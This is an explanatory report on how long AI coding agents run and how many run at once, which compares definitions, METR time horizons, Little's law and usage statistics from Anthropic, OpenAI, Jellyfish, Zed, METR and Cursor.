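# How many AI agents run at once, and for how long

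## What do "running at once" and "running for hours" mean?

AI agents are AI systems that use tools in a loop to carry out a task. An agent opens files, runs programs, checks the results and decides on the next step until it finishes or something stops it, whereas a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Two well-known agents that write software are OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. People now leave such agents to work alone, sometimes for hours, and often run several at once.

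The companies publish figures on how long agents work and how many work in parallel, but the units are easy to confuse. "Ten hours" can mean elapsed time, the combined working time of many agents, or the time a person would need for the same job. "Ten thousand agents" can mean ten thousand entries in a database or ten thousand programs working at the same time.

### One task with two subagents

There is no generally accepted definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one as any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. That includes a support bot that can look up an order number.

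Suppose a developer tells a coding agent at 10:00 to fix how an online shop handles dates. The agent reads the code for ten minutes and then starts two more agents. One writes tests and finishes at 10:30. The other searches the rest of the program for the same mistake and finishes at 10:40. Meanwhile, the first agent works on the repair until 10:50, when it stops to ask whether it should correct old orders too. The developer immediately says yes, and the agent finishes by 11:00.

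The two helpers are subagents, because an agent started them rather than a person. ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Codex Gets Subagent Support, Shifting Agentic Coding From Sequential to Parallel* (2026) reports that Codex has supported subagents since March 2026. A turn is the work between a person's instruction and the moment the agent stops, asks a question or is interrupted, so this job took two turns. Together they make up one run, a continuous piece of delegated work from start to finish. A session, called a thread in Codex, is a connected series of turns in one workspace. If the developer comes back to the same workspace the next morning and asks for a release note, that starts a third turn and a new run in the same session.

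| Quantity | Value for this run | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time of the run | 1 hour | 10:00 to 11:00 |
| Turn durations | 50 minutes and 10 minutes | the agent's question at 10:50 splits the run |
| Agent-hours | 1.83 | 60 + 20 + 30 minutes, one figure per agent |
| Human-time estimate | 4 hours, say | a judgement about a skilled programmer |
| Peak concurrency | 3 agents | from 10:10 to 10:30 |
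| Average concurrency | 1.83 agents | 110 agent-minutes spread over 60 minutes |

If the first agent had done everything itself, one step after another, the run would have taken 110 minutes of clock time and the same 1.83 agent-hours. Subagents shorten turns without reducing the work, as Anthropic notes about its own data, so turns can get shorter while agent activity increases.

Counting sessions or runs also requires being able to see them. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish because it runs the product. When other companies' agents call its models, Anthropic can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it can count individual tool calls but can't time a run.

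### Clock time, agent-hours and human time

Measuring a run in clock time requires a rule about waiting, because agents often wait for a model's reply, a test to finish, or a person's approval. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex by OpenAI staff and academics, counts an agent as active through any gap of up to 30 minutes between responses. It leaves out longer gaps, which often mean that the agent is paused or waiting for its user. Under that rule, a 25-minute wait for a test counts as running time, but a 40-minute wait does not. A looser rule produces far longer runs. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a service for agents that last "days, weeks, or months". According to its documentation, *Long-running agents*, such an agent sleeps whenever it has nothing to do and wakes for an email or an alarm, so it may exist for a month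 but work for only an hour.

Agent-hours are the running times of all agents added together. Johnston and colleagues measure daily activity this way. In June 2026, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile (only one in a hundred ran more) ran about 71 hours of Codex turns in an average day. That total could come from about three agents running around the clock, six running for half the day, or 71 running for one hour each, so it doesn't show how long any single turn lasted.

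OpenAI has since added a bigger unit, the agent-workday, which is eight agent-hours. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, puts the company's agents at 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 agent-hours. Again, no single agent need have worked for eight hours without a break.

The human-time estimate is the time a skilled person would need for a task, not the time an agent spends on it. Companies use it to sort tasks by size. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents may have taken ten minutes or all night. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* uses both measures. By May 2026, 70.2% of users had asked for something that would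 take a person more than an hour. The heaviest users inside the company generated more than 60 hours of agent turns a day. Only the second figure measures how long agents ran.

### METR's time horizon

The most quoted human-time figure is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that links the chance of success to the human time. If *t* is the human time and *p* the agent's chance of success, the curve has the form

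*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* log *t*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each model. At *p* = 50% the bracket *a* − *b* log *t* has to be zero, so the 50% horizon is *t* = e^(*a*/*b*). Asking for 80% success gives a shorter horizon from the same curve. The logarithm carries an assumption, namely that each multiplication of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten.

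The 50% horizon has risen so fast that METR has had trouble keeping up. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reports a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added in December 2025, reached nearly five hours. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Long tasks are expensive to time. METR (2026) acknowledged that in January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Its November 20 update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026; Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains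 Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models available in November 2026. He extrapolated this figure from Anthropic's internal index of model capability rather than measuring it. Naam reproduces the estimate in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to dispute what people infer from it. Measured horizons are also imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. An error of that size would change a horizon of 35 hours to as little as 15 or as much as 80.

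None of these numbers measures how long an agent runs. METR says so explicitly, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It does not publish the agents' own times because they depend so heavily on the computing provider and the setup. Human time also adds up differently from agent-hours. If a thousand agents each spend an hour on a separate maths problem, they run for a thousand agent-hours in total, but METR would call this a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand workers could each take one problem.

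A figure in human time also depends on which tasks were chosen and which people were timed. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its testers have little background in them, more like a new hire than the person who wrote the code. Real work inside a company is messier, and the people who do it know it well. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after he adjusts for faulty tasks and tools) and about nine minutes at Google. Claude Mythos Preview reached the same success rate on METR's tasks at four hours. Part of this gap arises because an insider may need only a fraction of the time that METR's testers take, though Naam takes the gap as proof that the benchmark misleads. METR has never offered its horizon as a measure of everyday work.

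### Registered, active and simultaneous agents

A published count of agents created or registered can be far larger than the number running at once. In an example from Cloudflare, 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, so about 100 are active at any moment. That is a hundredfold difference, and it can be much larger if people have abandoned most of the agents they created.

The number of agents active in a period falls between the two, and it grows with the length of the period. If each of Cloudflare's 10,000 agents runs once a day for 14.4 minutes (1 per cent of the day), all 10,000 are active that day, but the average concurrency, the number running at a typical moment, is 100.

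Peak concurrency is the largest number of agents running at the same moment, and anyone buying computers to run them needs to know it. It depends on the schedule. If the agents' work were spread evenly over the day, there would never be much more than 100 running at once. But Cloudflare's sample program checks its deadlines every day at 9:00. If all 10,000 agents started their day's work then, they would all run at once for 14.4 minutes and none would run for the rest of the day. The average would still be 100, which is the number to use for estimating how much work gets done.

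The published figure for individual users is usually a peak, counted generously. Johnston and colleagues take each user's highest number of overlapping turns in a week, counting any overlap of at least 30 seconds. A developer who had three Codex threads working at once for one minute on Tuesday, and a single thread for the rest of the week, counts as a user with three concurrent agents. Because the measure counts threads, a subagent adds to it only if the logs treat that subagent as a separate thread.

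### From length to number

One formula connects how long agents run with how many run at once. It is Little's law, after John Little, who proved it in 1961 for queues of any kind:

average number running = runs started per minute × mean length in minutes

If *r* runs start each minute, *rT* runs start over a long period of *T* minutes. If a run lasts *m* minutes on average, together they use *rTm* agent-minutes. Dividing by *T* gives an average of *rm* agents running at once. This holds even if the runs differ from one another, as long as starts and finishes roughly balance over the period.

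If 1,000 agents start each minute and run for an average of 45 seconds, or 0.75 minutes, 750 are running at once. If they run for an average of 45 minutes instead, 45,000 are running at once.

The two lengths come from Claude Code, where the median turn lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026 and the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, had reached about 45 minutes. But Little's law uses the mean, not the median or the 99.9th percentile. Suppose nine turns in ten take 45 seconds and the tenth takes ten minutes. The median is still 45 seconds, but the mean is 1.675 minutes, so 1,000 starts a minute keep 1,675 agents running, not the 750 calculated from the median. Long turns also make up a larger share of the turns running at any moment than of all turns started. At the same rate of starts, if 999 turns in every thousand take 45 seconds and one takes 45 minutes, about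 794 agents are running at a typical moment, and 45 of them, nearly 6%, are on long turns.

Subagents require one more correction. If developers collectively started the date-repair job from the example above once every minute, Little's law would give 60 runs in progress at a typical moment, since each lasts an hour. But each run uses 110 agent-minutes, so 110 agents would be at work.

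## How long do agents work before they stop?

A typical turn of a coding agent lasts less than a minute, and about one turn in a thousand lasts 45 minutes or more. Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code over several months and reported both figures in its study of February 18, 2026. In the same study, the company claims that AI models could already work more independently than people let them.

### Anthropic's turn durations

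The study times each turn from when Claude Code starts work until it stops for any reason. Anthropic can't link the requests of customers' agents into sessions, so for those agents the study examines a random sample of 998,481 individual tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as opening a file). Nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The sample can't be used to measure how long a job took. It also overrepresents agents that make many calls, since a job with 200 calls is about a hundred times as likely to appear as a job with two.

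The durations therefore cover one product, mainly programming work, and only interactive use, in which a person gives instructions and reads the replies. That person may also have been approving actions during some of the long turns, because Claude Code at the time asked for permission before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 past sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 past sessions did so in more than 40%.

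The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was about as stable. However, the seven-day rolling average of the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Anthropic expected the lower percentiles to stay flat because the product was growing fast and new users give the agent less freedom.

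The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each release, so the study also attributes the increase to experienced users trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious tasks, and to improvements in Claude Code itself.

From mid-January the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat, and the study elsewhere puts it at about 42 minutes. Anthropic guesses at two reasons: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more narrowly defined work tasks. It thinks other causes probably contributed too. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, interprets the end of the same chart as a dip followed by a rebound when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

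Anthropic does not seem to have updated these durations since. Its *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but measures work in actions rather than minutes. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100, with about five per instruction in a typical novice's session and twelve in an expert's. A typical session had about four turns, so if the longest turns were spread evenly across sessions, about one session in 250 would include one of the longest 0.1% of turns. The study excludes non-interactive use, such as scripts that start the agent automatically, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

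Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have run by default without asking users to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Because of this change, turns may well be longer now than in February.

### Figures from other sources

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses Claude Code telemetry from companies, with data up to late April 2026. The median time an agent works before stopping is one minute, but that is also the smallest value the method allows. The 95th percentile is 8 minutes and the 99th is 27. The 99.9th is 94 minutes, about twice the highest value in Anthropic's chart.

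Much of that difference may come from the definition of a turn. Jellyfish Research counts a turn from the first minute of agent activity after the user's input until just before the user's next input, including idle gaps. If an agent finishes at noon and its user replies at one o'clock, that turn could include the extra hour, whereas Anthropic's measurement ends at noon. The Jellyfish report also uses both "sessions" and "turns" for the same durations.

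The smooth climb disappears when Jellyfish Research splits the data by model. The 99.9th percentile for Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 70 and 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7, it rose above 150 minutes during early adoption, then settled near 90 by late April. Jellyfish concludes that new models increase the time agents can run, but 90 minutes is within Opus 4.6's range. The spike could also have come from users trying the new model on unusually large jobs for a few weeks.

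*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using a public data set of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who log their work with coding agents and publish the logs alongside their code. In the Claude Code sessions, recorded between January and September 2026, the median turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half. The 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes over the whole period, but it varied from week to week, while the median hardly changed.

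These developers are early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from the tool maker's own code. The data set includes a session's logs only if the developer kept some of the code the agent produced, so it may underrepresent long turns that produced nothing useful.

The two studies differ on whether agents stop more often to ask questions or because users interrupt them. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In over a third of its pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent asked in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users also corrected or rejected the agent's work after roughly 46% of prompts, which means many short turns are part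 of a longer exchange about the same job.

Zed, a code editor that runs agents from several companies, publishes turn times from users who agree to share them. Zed's *Agent Metrics* gives a median of 54.5 seconds for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the week of March 29, 2026, and a 90th percentile of 425 seconds, or about seven minutes. Zed's undated dashboard shows medians between 41 and 63 seconds for several agents, so turns of about a minute aren't unique to Claude Code.

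| Source | Turns covered | Period | Median | Upper percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | all interactive Claude Code use | October 2025 to January 2026 | about 45 seconds | not given here | from under 25 to over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code at companies, idle gaps included | to late April 2026 | 1 minute (the minimum) | 95th: 8 minutes | 94 minutes |
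| Baumann and colleagues | Claude Code, open-source developers | January to September 2026 | about 20 seconds | 90th: under 90 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Zed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Zed's own agent | week of March 29, 2026 | 54.5 seconds | 90th: about 7 minutes | not given |

In all the sources, half of turns end within about a minute. The sources differ more on moderately long turns, with the 90th percentile almost five times as high in Zed as among the open-source developers. That may be due to differences in the users, the software or how the start and end of a turn are defined.

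### Long turns in a snapshot

Long turns are rare, but an agent at work at any given moment is more likely to be in one than their share of all turns suggests. In the earlier example of 999 turns of 45 seconds and one of 45 minutes, the long turn takes up nearly 6% of the running time because it lasts 60 times as long as each of the others.

Turns of intermediate length take up a substantial share of the total time. According to percentiles from Jellyfish Research, out of 1,000 turns, 500 take one minute, 450 take 1 to 8 minutes, 40 take 8 to 27, nine take 27 to 94, and one takes at least 94. The ten longest turns would account for 6% of the total time even if they were as short as these ranges allow and all the others were as long as possible. If turns instead lie near the geometric middle of each range, the ten longest account for about 19%, and the mean turn lasts 2.9 minutes, nearly three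 times the median.

Little's law uses the mean duration, which few of these sources publish. Baumann and colleagues give a mean of 6.3 minutes when the user wanted code written or changed, and 3.5 minutes when the user wanted code explained or tested. Both are hard to reconcile with their percentiles. If half of all turns take at most 20 seconds and the next 40% take at most 90, those 90% of turns add at most 46 seconds to the mean. For the mean to reach 6.3 minutes, the slowest 10% would have to average about 55 minutes, but only one turn in a thousand lasts longer than that. The means may be higher because they include other agents, whereas the percentiles cover only Claude Code, or because a few turns lasted for days.

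If agents start at the same rate, a mean run of 6.3 minutes results in more than eight times as many agents running at once as a mean run of 45 seconds.

### Waiting during long turns

An agent whose turn lasts an hour may spend much of it waiting. In a small sample of the longest turns, Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process. Another woke every ten minutes to check on something and produced no output. Jellyfish attributes many other long turns to slow test suites, data jobs and outside systems. Work on logins and access rights had the lowest share of idle time.

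Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, accounted for every second of a night in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of his iPhone app, one after another, in 14.6 hours. A manager session started a new agent for each feature and approved its plan. The agent built the feature and used tests and a screen recording to show that it worked, and then two other agents reviewed the result. The language model was working for only 26% of the night, about 3.8 hours. The rest of the time included running tests, building the app, checking it in a phone simulator and waiting for the next message. An AI agent categorized the time from the logs and estimated that it had put about 10% of it in the wrong category.

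Several feature agents worked in turn that night. Each feature took about 80 minutes on average, and the manager session then started the next. After a few changes to the process, Blahunka's next run produced twice as many features. The 26% comes from one developer's work on an app that needs slow tests, so it isn't a reliable figure for agents in general. It does show that clock time can far exceed the time a model spends working.

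Longer turns also produce more commits (saved sets of code changes). In data from Jellyfish Research, turns above the 99.9th percentile in length led to 0.404 commits each, compared with 0.020 for turns below the 90th percentile. The Jellyfish report therefore calls long-running agents more productive. But those turns also last more than 20 times as long, so the difference doesn't show that the agents got more done per hour.

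### Agents outside programming

Nearly all of these durations come from programming. For other work, the best evidence is a survey of developers that measures limits on agents in steps rather than time. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 systems in use or being piloted, in fields such as finance, technology and corporate services. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

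Pan and colleagues report that teams chose these limits deliberately, giving up some capability to keep their agents controllable, because reliability was their biggest problem. Many agents follow a fixed workflow, and people check the results. Most of these agents would not run for hours with a stronger model unless developers also redesigned the system around it.

Ten steps can take ten seconds or most of a day. In the survey, 66% of the systems were allowed minutes or longer to answer, including 17% with no set limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had agents that could work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. Only five needed immediate responses, for example in voice calls. These answers describe how much delay people tolerate, and actual run times could be much shorter.

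The respondents came largely from events and networks around the University of California, Berkeley, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The survey also closed before Claude Opus 4.5 and later models came into wide use, so developers may have relaxed their limits since.

### Could models work alone for longer?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. OpenAI and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, make a similar case, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Set out step by step, the argument runs:

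1. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours.
2. In practice, even the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasts only about 42 minutes, and the median turn is far shorter.
3. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, so something other than model capability was holding them back.
4. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. More independence went along with better results.
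5. Therefore existing models could work more independently than users let them.

The gap between five hours of human time and 42 minutes of clock time adds almost no support to the argument that users give models less latitude than they could handle. Anthropic says the two figures together suggest this, though it also warns that they are not directly comparable. Agents are typically several times faster than people, and at seven times human speed a five-hour task takes 43 minutes, about the length of the 99.9th percentile turn.

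It is easy to confuse how long an agent runs with how long its task would take a human. Baumann and colleagues compare their 55 minutes with a METR estimate of 12 human hours. Jellyfish Research reads METR's trend as a forecast that agents will be able to run for four hours by the end of 2026.

METR's 50% success rate is low for unsupervised work. A user who expects half of all attempts to fail has good reason to give an agent smaller tasks, particularly when mistakes are hard to spot. METR's tasks also have no consequences outside the test.

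Another objection is that the argument relies on the longest one in a thousand turns, which became longer while the typical turn did not change. Anthropic replies that the longest turns are the most informative about ambitious uses, which is reasonable if the question is where use is heading. But they don't show that users are holding the agent back in the other 999. Most of those turns may be short because the request was small, such as renaming a file or explaining an error message.

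Users interrupted only about 5% of turns when new to the tool and about 9% when experienced, so impatience or nervousness is probably not the main limit on how long the agent works. In the other turns, the agent finished or stopped to ask something. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users can still limit an agent in advance by giving it only small jobs, but we can't tell from turn durations whether they do this out of caution or because they have no large jobs to give.

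Faster models also complicate the trend, because they shorten turns without reducing autonomy. Anthropic mentions a fast mode in which Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as quickly. A 45-minute turn spent entirely on model output would shrink to 18 minutes. If the model worked for only 26% of the turn, as on Blahunka's night, the turn would shrink to about 38 minutes.

Turns can also grow longer without agents becoming more independent. In Zed's data, the 90th-percentile turn length for Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 44% in three weeks of March 2026, from 294 to 425 seconds. Zed could not tell whether the cause was overloaded servers, the model's handling of long inputs or something else.

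This weakens the inference from the smooth curve, which could appear even if capability is the main limit. A new model that can take on longer tasks but also works faster might leave turn durations unchanged on the day of its release. Users also switch models gradually, and a seven-day average smooths out sudden changes.

The user base also changed, which can lower the 99.9th percentile even if existing users work as before. Suppose 1,000 turns out of a million last over 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If new users then add another million turns, all under 45 minutes, only 0.05% of turns exceed 45 minutes and the 99.9th percentile drops. This could explain the decline after mid-January. It also helps Anthropic's case. Inexperienced users were joining during the rise before January, so established users may have lengthened their longest turns by more than the chart shows.

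The results from Anthropic's own staff don't rely on a comparison with human time, but models improved between August and December 2025, so staff may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. The results would then show that people adjusted to better models, but not that they had left any capability unused. Another weakness is that Claude itself judged how hard each task was and whether it had succeeded.

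Large differences in how groups use the same models are better evidence of an overhang. Johnston and colleagues argue that if capability alone determined use, Codex use would look similar wherever the same model was available. But OpenAI's staff use Codex far more intensively than its customers do. The paper attributes such gaps to differences in access to files and systems, management expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for checking results. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits, and much of their work suits agents well.

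Some capability probably does go unused, but timid users may account for less of it than the word "overhang" implies. A company that can't check an agent's work, or can't give it access to the right files, has a practical reason to keep the agent's turns short. Developers set the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found, for example, because they did not trust the agents to stay reliable. Whether a model "can handle" more autonomy depends on how much failure is acceptable and who would notice it.

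### Larger requests to Codex

Codex users have been handing over bigger jobs. Johnston and colleagues report that, among sampled individual users, the share who made at least one request in a month that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request that would take more than one hour rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

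These estimates of human time measure the size of each request, not how long Codex ran. The model gpt-5-mini read each request and estimated how many minutes of hands-on work a person would need to complete it without AI. It was instructed to ignore waiting, approvals, builds and the AI's own running time. Requests count even if Codex fails at them.

The sample consisted of 0.1% of individual accounts, drawn from those whose owners allow OpenAI to train models on their data, and excluded business accounts. A user needs only one very large request in a month to count, so the share can rise simply because people use Codex more often. If every request had the same small, constant chance of being an eight-hour job, users would have had to send about 14 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the whole increase. That is a lot of growth for five months, so part of the rise probably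 reflects larger tasks. The first request of a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to need over an hour of human work.

The estimates are rough. Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solutions, and they were generally too long, partly because those solvers are exceptionally quick. Contest problems are small and self-contained, so the test is more useful for checking whether the model can tell easy requests from hard ones than whether it can tell a four-hour job from an eight-hour one.

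METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) reports a closer check of a similar method that used a different prompt. Staff members estimated how long 34 pieces of their own or a colleague's work would have taken without AI. A model's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of theirs, with some larger misses. If the Codex estimates are off by a factor of three, a job estimated at eight hours might take a person anywhere from under three hours to 24.

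## How many agents does one user run at once?

Most people who use coding agents run one or two at a time. In the week before June 11, 2026, about a third of Codex users outside OpenAI had two or more agents running at the same time at least once. Among OpenAI staff, about nine in ten did. These figures are based on each person's peak, and even people with high peaks seem to spend most of their time with a single agent.

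### Peak concurrency in Codex

The Codex figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who used OpenAI's logs to compare three populations: individual users on a personal plan (Free, Go, Plus or Pro), organisational users on a Business or Enterprise plan, and OpenAI's own workers. Johnston and colleagues treat OpenAI's workers as a preview of heavy use, not as a typical workforce. Most of the paper's charts end on June 11, 2026. The growth curves use a 3% sample of users, and the breakdown of tasks uses a 4% sample. They report neither a sample size nor a margin of error for concurrency.

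The concurrency figures are weekly peaks, and they count only turns in different threads that overlap for at least 30 seconds. That minimum excludes many brief overlaps. If two 45-second turns (the median length in Claude Code) overlap at random, the overlap lasts 30 seconds or more only a third of the time.

By this measure, 63.9% of individual users and 67.4% of organisational users never ran two agents at once that week. Most of the others peaked at two. Across all users, a little over 10% reached three or more.

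Codex users with a company account run agents in parallel slightly less often than those with a personal one. A likely reason is that individual Codex users are a more select group. Fewer than 1% of the individuals who used ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of organisational users, and someone who seeks out a coding agent alone is probably keener than someone whose employer provides it. Running agents in parallel is therefore rare among OpenAI's customers as a whole. Multiplying the share who use Codex by the share of Codex users who run agents in parallel gives fewer than four in 1,000 individual users and about 6% of organisational users, though the two shares cover different periods.

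Only 10.7% of OpenAI's staff kept to one agent all week, and 28.6% ran five or more at some point. Johnston and colleagues describe these workers as overseeing a team of agents. A weekly peak is weak evidence for that, because someone counts as running five agents even if five turns overlapped only once, for half a minute. On June 11, half of the employees using Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours or less, so they had none running for most of the working day.

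### Do half of Codex users run tasks in parallel?

OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (June 2, 2026) reports that about half of users run two or more Codex tasks in parallel at least once in a day, up from under a third in mid-April.

The daily share is hard to reconcile with the paper, which reports a lower weekly share, at 36.1% of individual users and 32.6% of organisational users. The weekly share should be at least as high as the daily one, because anyone who runs two tasks at once on a given day has also done so that week. The paper also covers slightly later dates, and parallel use was growing fast, which should have made its figures higher still.

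The two percentages may differ because they have different denominators. A daily figure probably leaves out people who did not open Codex that day, and those are mostly light users. Suppose 100 people use Codex in a working week. Of these, 36 run tasks in parallel every day, and the other 64 use Codex only every second day and never run tasks in parallel. The weekly share is 36%, but on a typical day 36 of the 68 active users run tasks in parallel, or 53%.

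The definitions may also differ. OpenAI does not say what a task is or how long two tasks must overlap to count as simultaneous. If a few seconds are enough, or if subagents and scheduled jobs count as tasks, the share would be higher than under the paper's rule. OpenAI's own staff can't explain the gap, because they would have to make up about a quarter of Codex's 5 million weekly users.

Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* gives a third version, based on an early copy of the same OpenAI report. It puts the share at more than 60%, up from less than half in mid-April. Axios later corrected other details of the story but not this one. OpenAI may have changed its definition or data between the early copy and the published report, but neither OpenAI nor Axios explains the discrepancy. OpenAI's paper does not mention the 50% figure.

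The paper's weekly figures are better to quote because their definition is public. In both versions of the June 2 report, parallel use rose by a large amount within about seven weeks. OpenAI also says that the shift lets one knowledge worker operate at the scale of a small team, but having two tasks open at some point in the day falls far short of that.

### Claude Code at companies

The best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* uses about 19 million rows of Claude Code telemetry from a 30-day period to count how many of a user's sessions are active in the same time interval. Jellyfish dates the study to April 2026 in its later report on the first half of the year.

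Over the 30 days, 84% of users peaked at one or two agents, 11.4% at three and 4.7% at four or more. So about 16% reached three or more, compared with a little over 10% in Codex. The two results are closer than they look, because a user's peak over 30 days is at least as high as their peak in any week of that period.

The sample consists of companies that use Jellyfish's product, and a company that pays to measure its engineers' work may also push them harder to use agents. The data cover only Claude Code, so someone who runs Claude Code in one window and Codex in another counts as running one agent. Jellyfish also can't see subagents that start within a session, or tell whether a user's parallel sessions belong to the same project.

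Many of the users in the 84% had barely used the tool. The median user who never had more than one agent running was active for 0.7 hours in the 30 days and committed no code. The median user who reached four or more was active for 32.5 hours. A user's peak tends to rise with hours of use, whatever their habits, because more hours bring more chances for two sessions to overlap.

For the same reason, the study gives little support to its claim that people who run several agents are more productive per hour. The median was 2.3 commits an hour among people who reached four agents and zero among those who stayed at one, but many in the second group may have tried Claude Code only once or twice.

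### Peaks and typical use

Jellyfish also measured how much time people spend at each level, which OpenAI's paper does not report. Of more than 7 million minutes of active time, only 6.1% involved several agents at once. If two agents were running throughout that 6.1%, the average over all active time would be 1.06 agents. Even with four, it would be less than 1.2.

The users who peaked at four or more agents also spent over 80% of their active time with one agent running. They had two running for 13.8% of the time and four or more for 3.9%, for an average of about 1.3 agents. Such a user was active for 32.5 hours in 30 days, so "runs four agents" describes only about an hour and a quarter of that time.

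Figures for whole companies can also confuse peak use with typical use. Jellyfish sorts companies by their users' peak number of parallel agents, so its statement that the "majority of companies are running 2 agents in parallel" describes peaks, and that group includes peaks of three. In the 2.5% of companies it labels "Fleet+", the median user's peak is above six, but even these companies have several agents running for only 14% of their active time.

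METR found a similar pattern when it examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It calculated how many agents each person ran at once, on average, while at least one session was active. Six of the seven averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents, not counting subagents. The seventh averaged only 2.32, although he often has ten or more terminal windows open and organises his working day around running agents in parallel. He keeps separate copies of the same code so that agents don't interfere with each other, and writes detailed plans that sometimes let an agent work alone for one to three hours or more. He used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on an average active day.

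METR's figures also suggest how much Jellyfish misses by not detecting subagents. Including them raised the average by 2% to 10% for six of the staff, and by 18%, to 2.74, for the heaviest user. METR warns that his average may be inflated because he sometimes puts an agent in a loop that repeatedly feeds it the same instructions, and it can keep running without doing real work.

A January sample of seven people at one research organisation can't represent all users, and subagents have probably become more common since. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, reports that 81% of its power users used subagents on June 29, 2026, compared with 15% of users in the middle band. For heavy users, counts that leave out subagents may now be well below the number of agents running.

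### Cursor's heaviest users

Newer figures from Cursor appear in Hollick's *The asymmetry of token consumption*, an undated analysis of the previous 28 days. Among the most engaged users, 86.6% opened a new agent chat at least once while another agent was still running, and 40.4% did so while at least two others were running. For users between the 50th and 90th percentiles, the shares were 25.2% and 3.1%.

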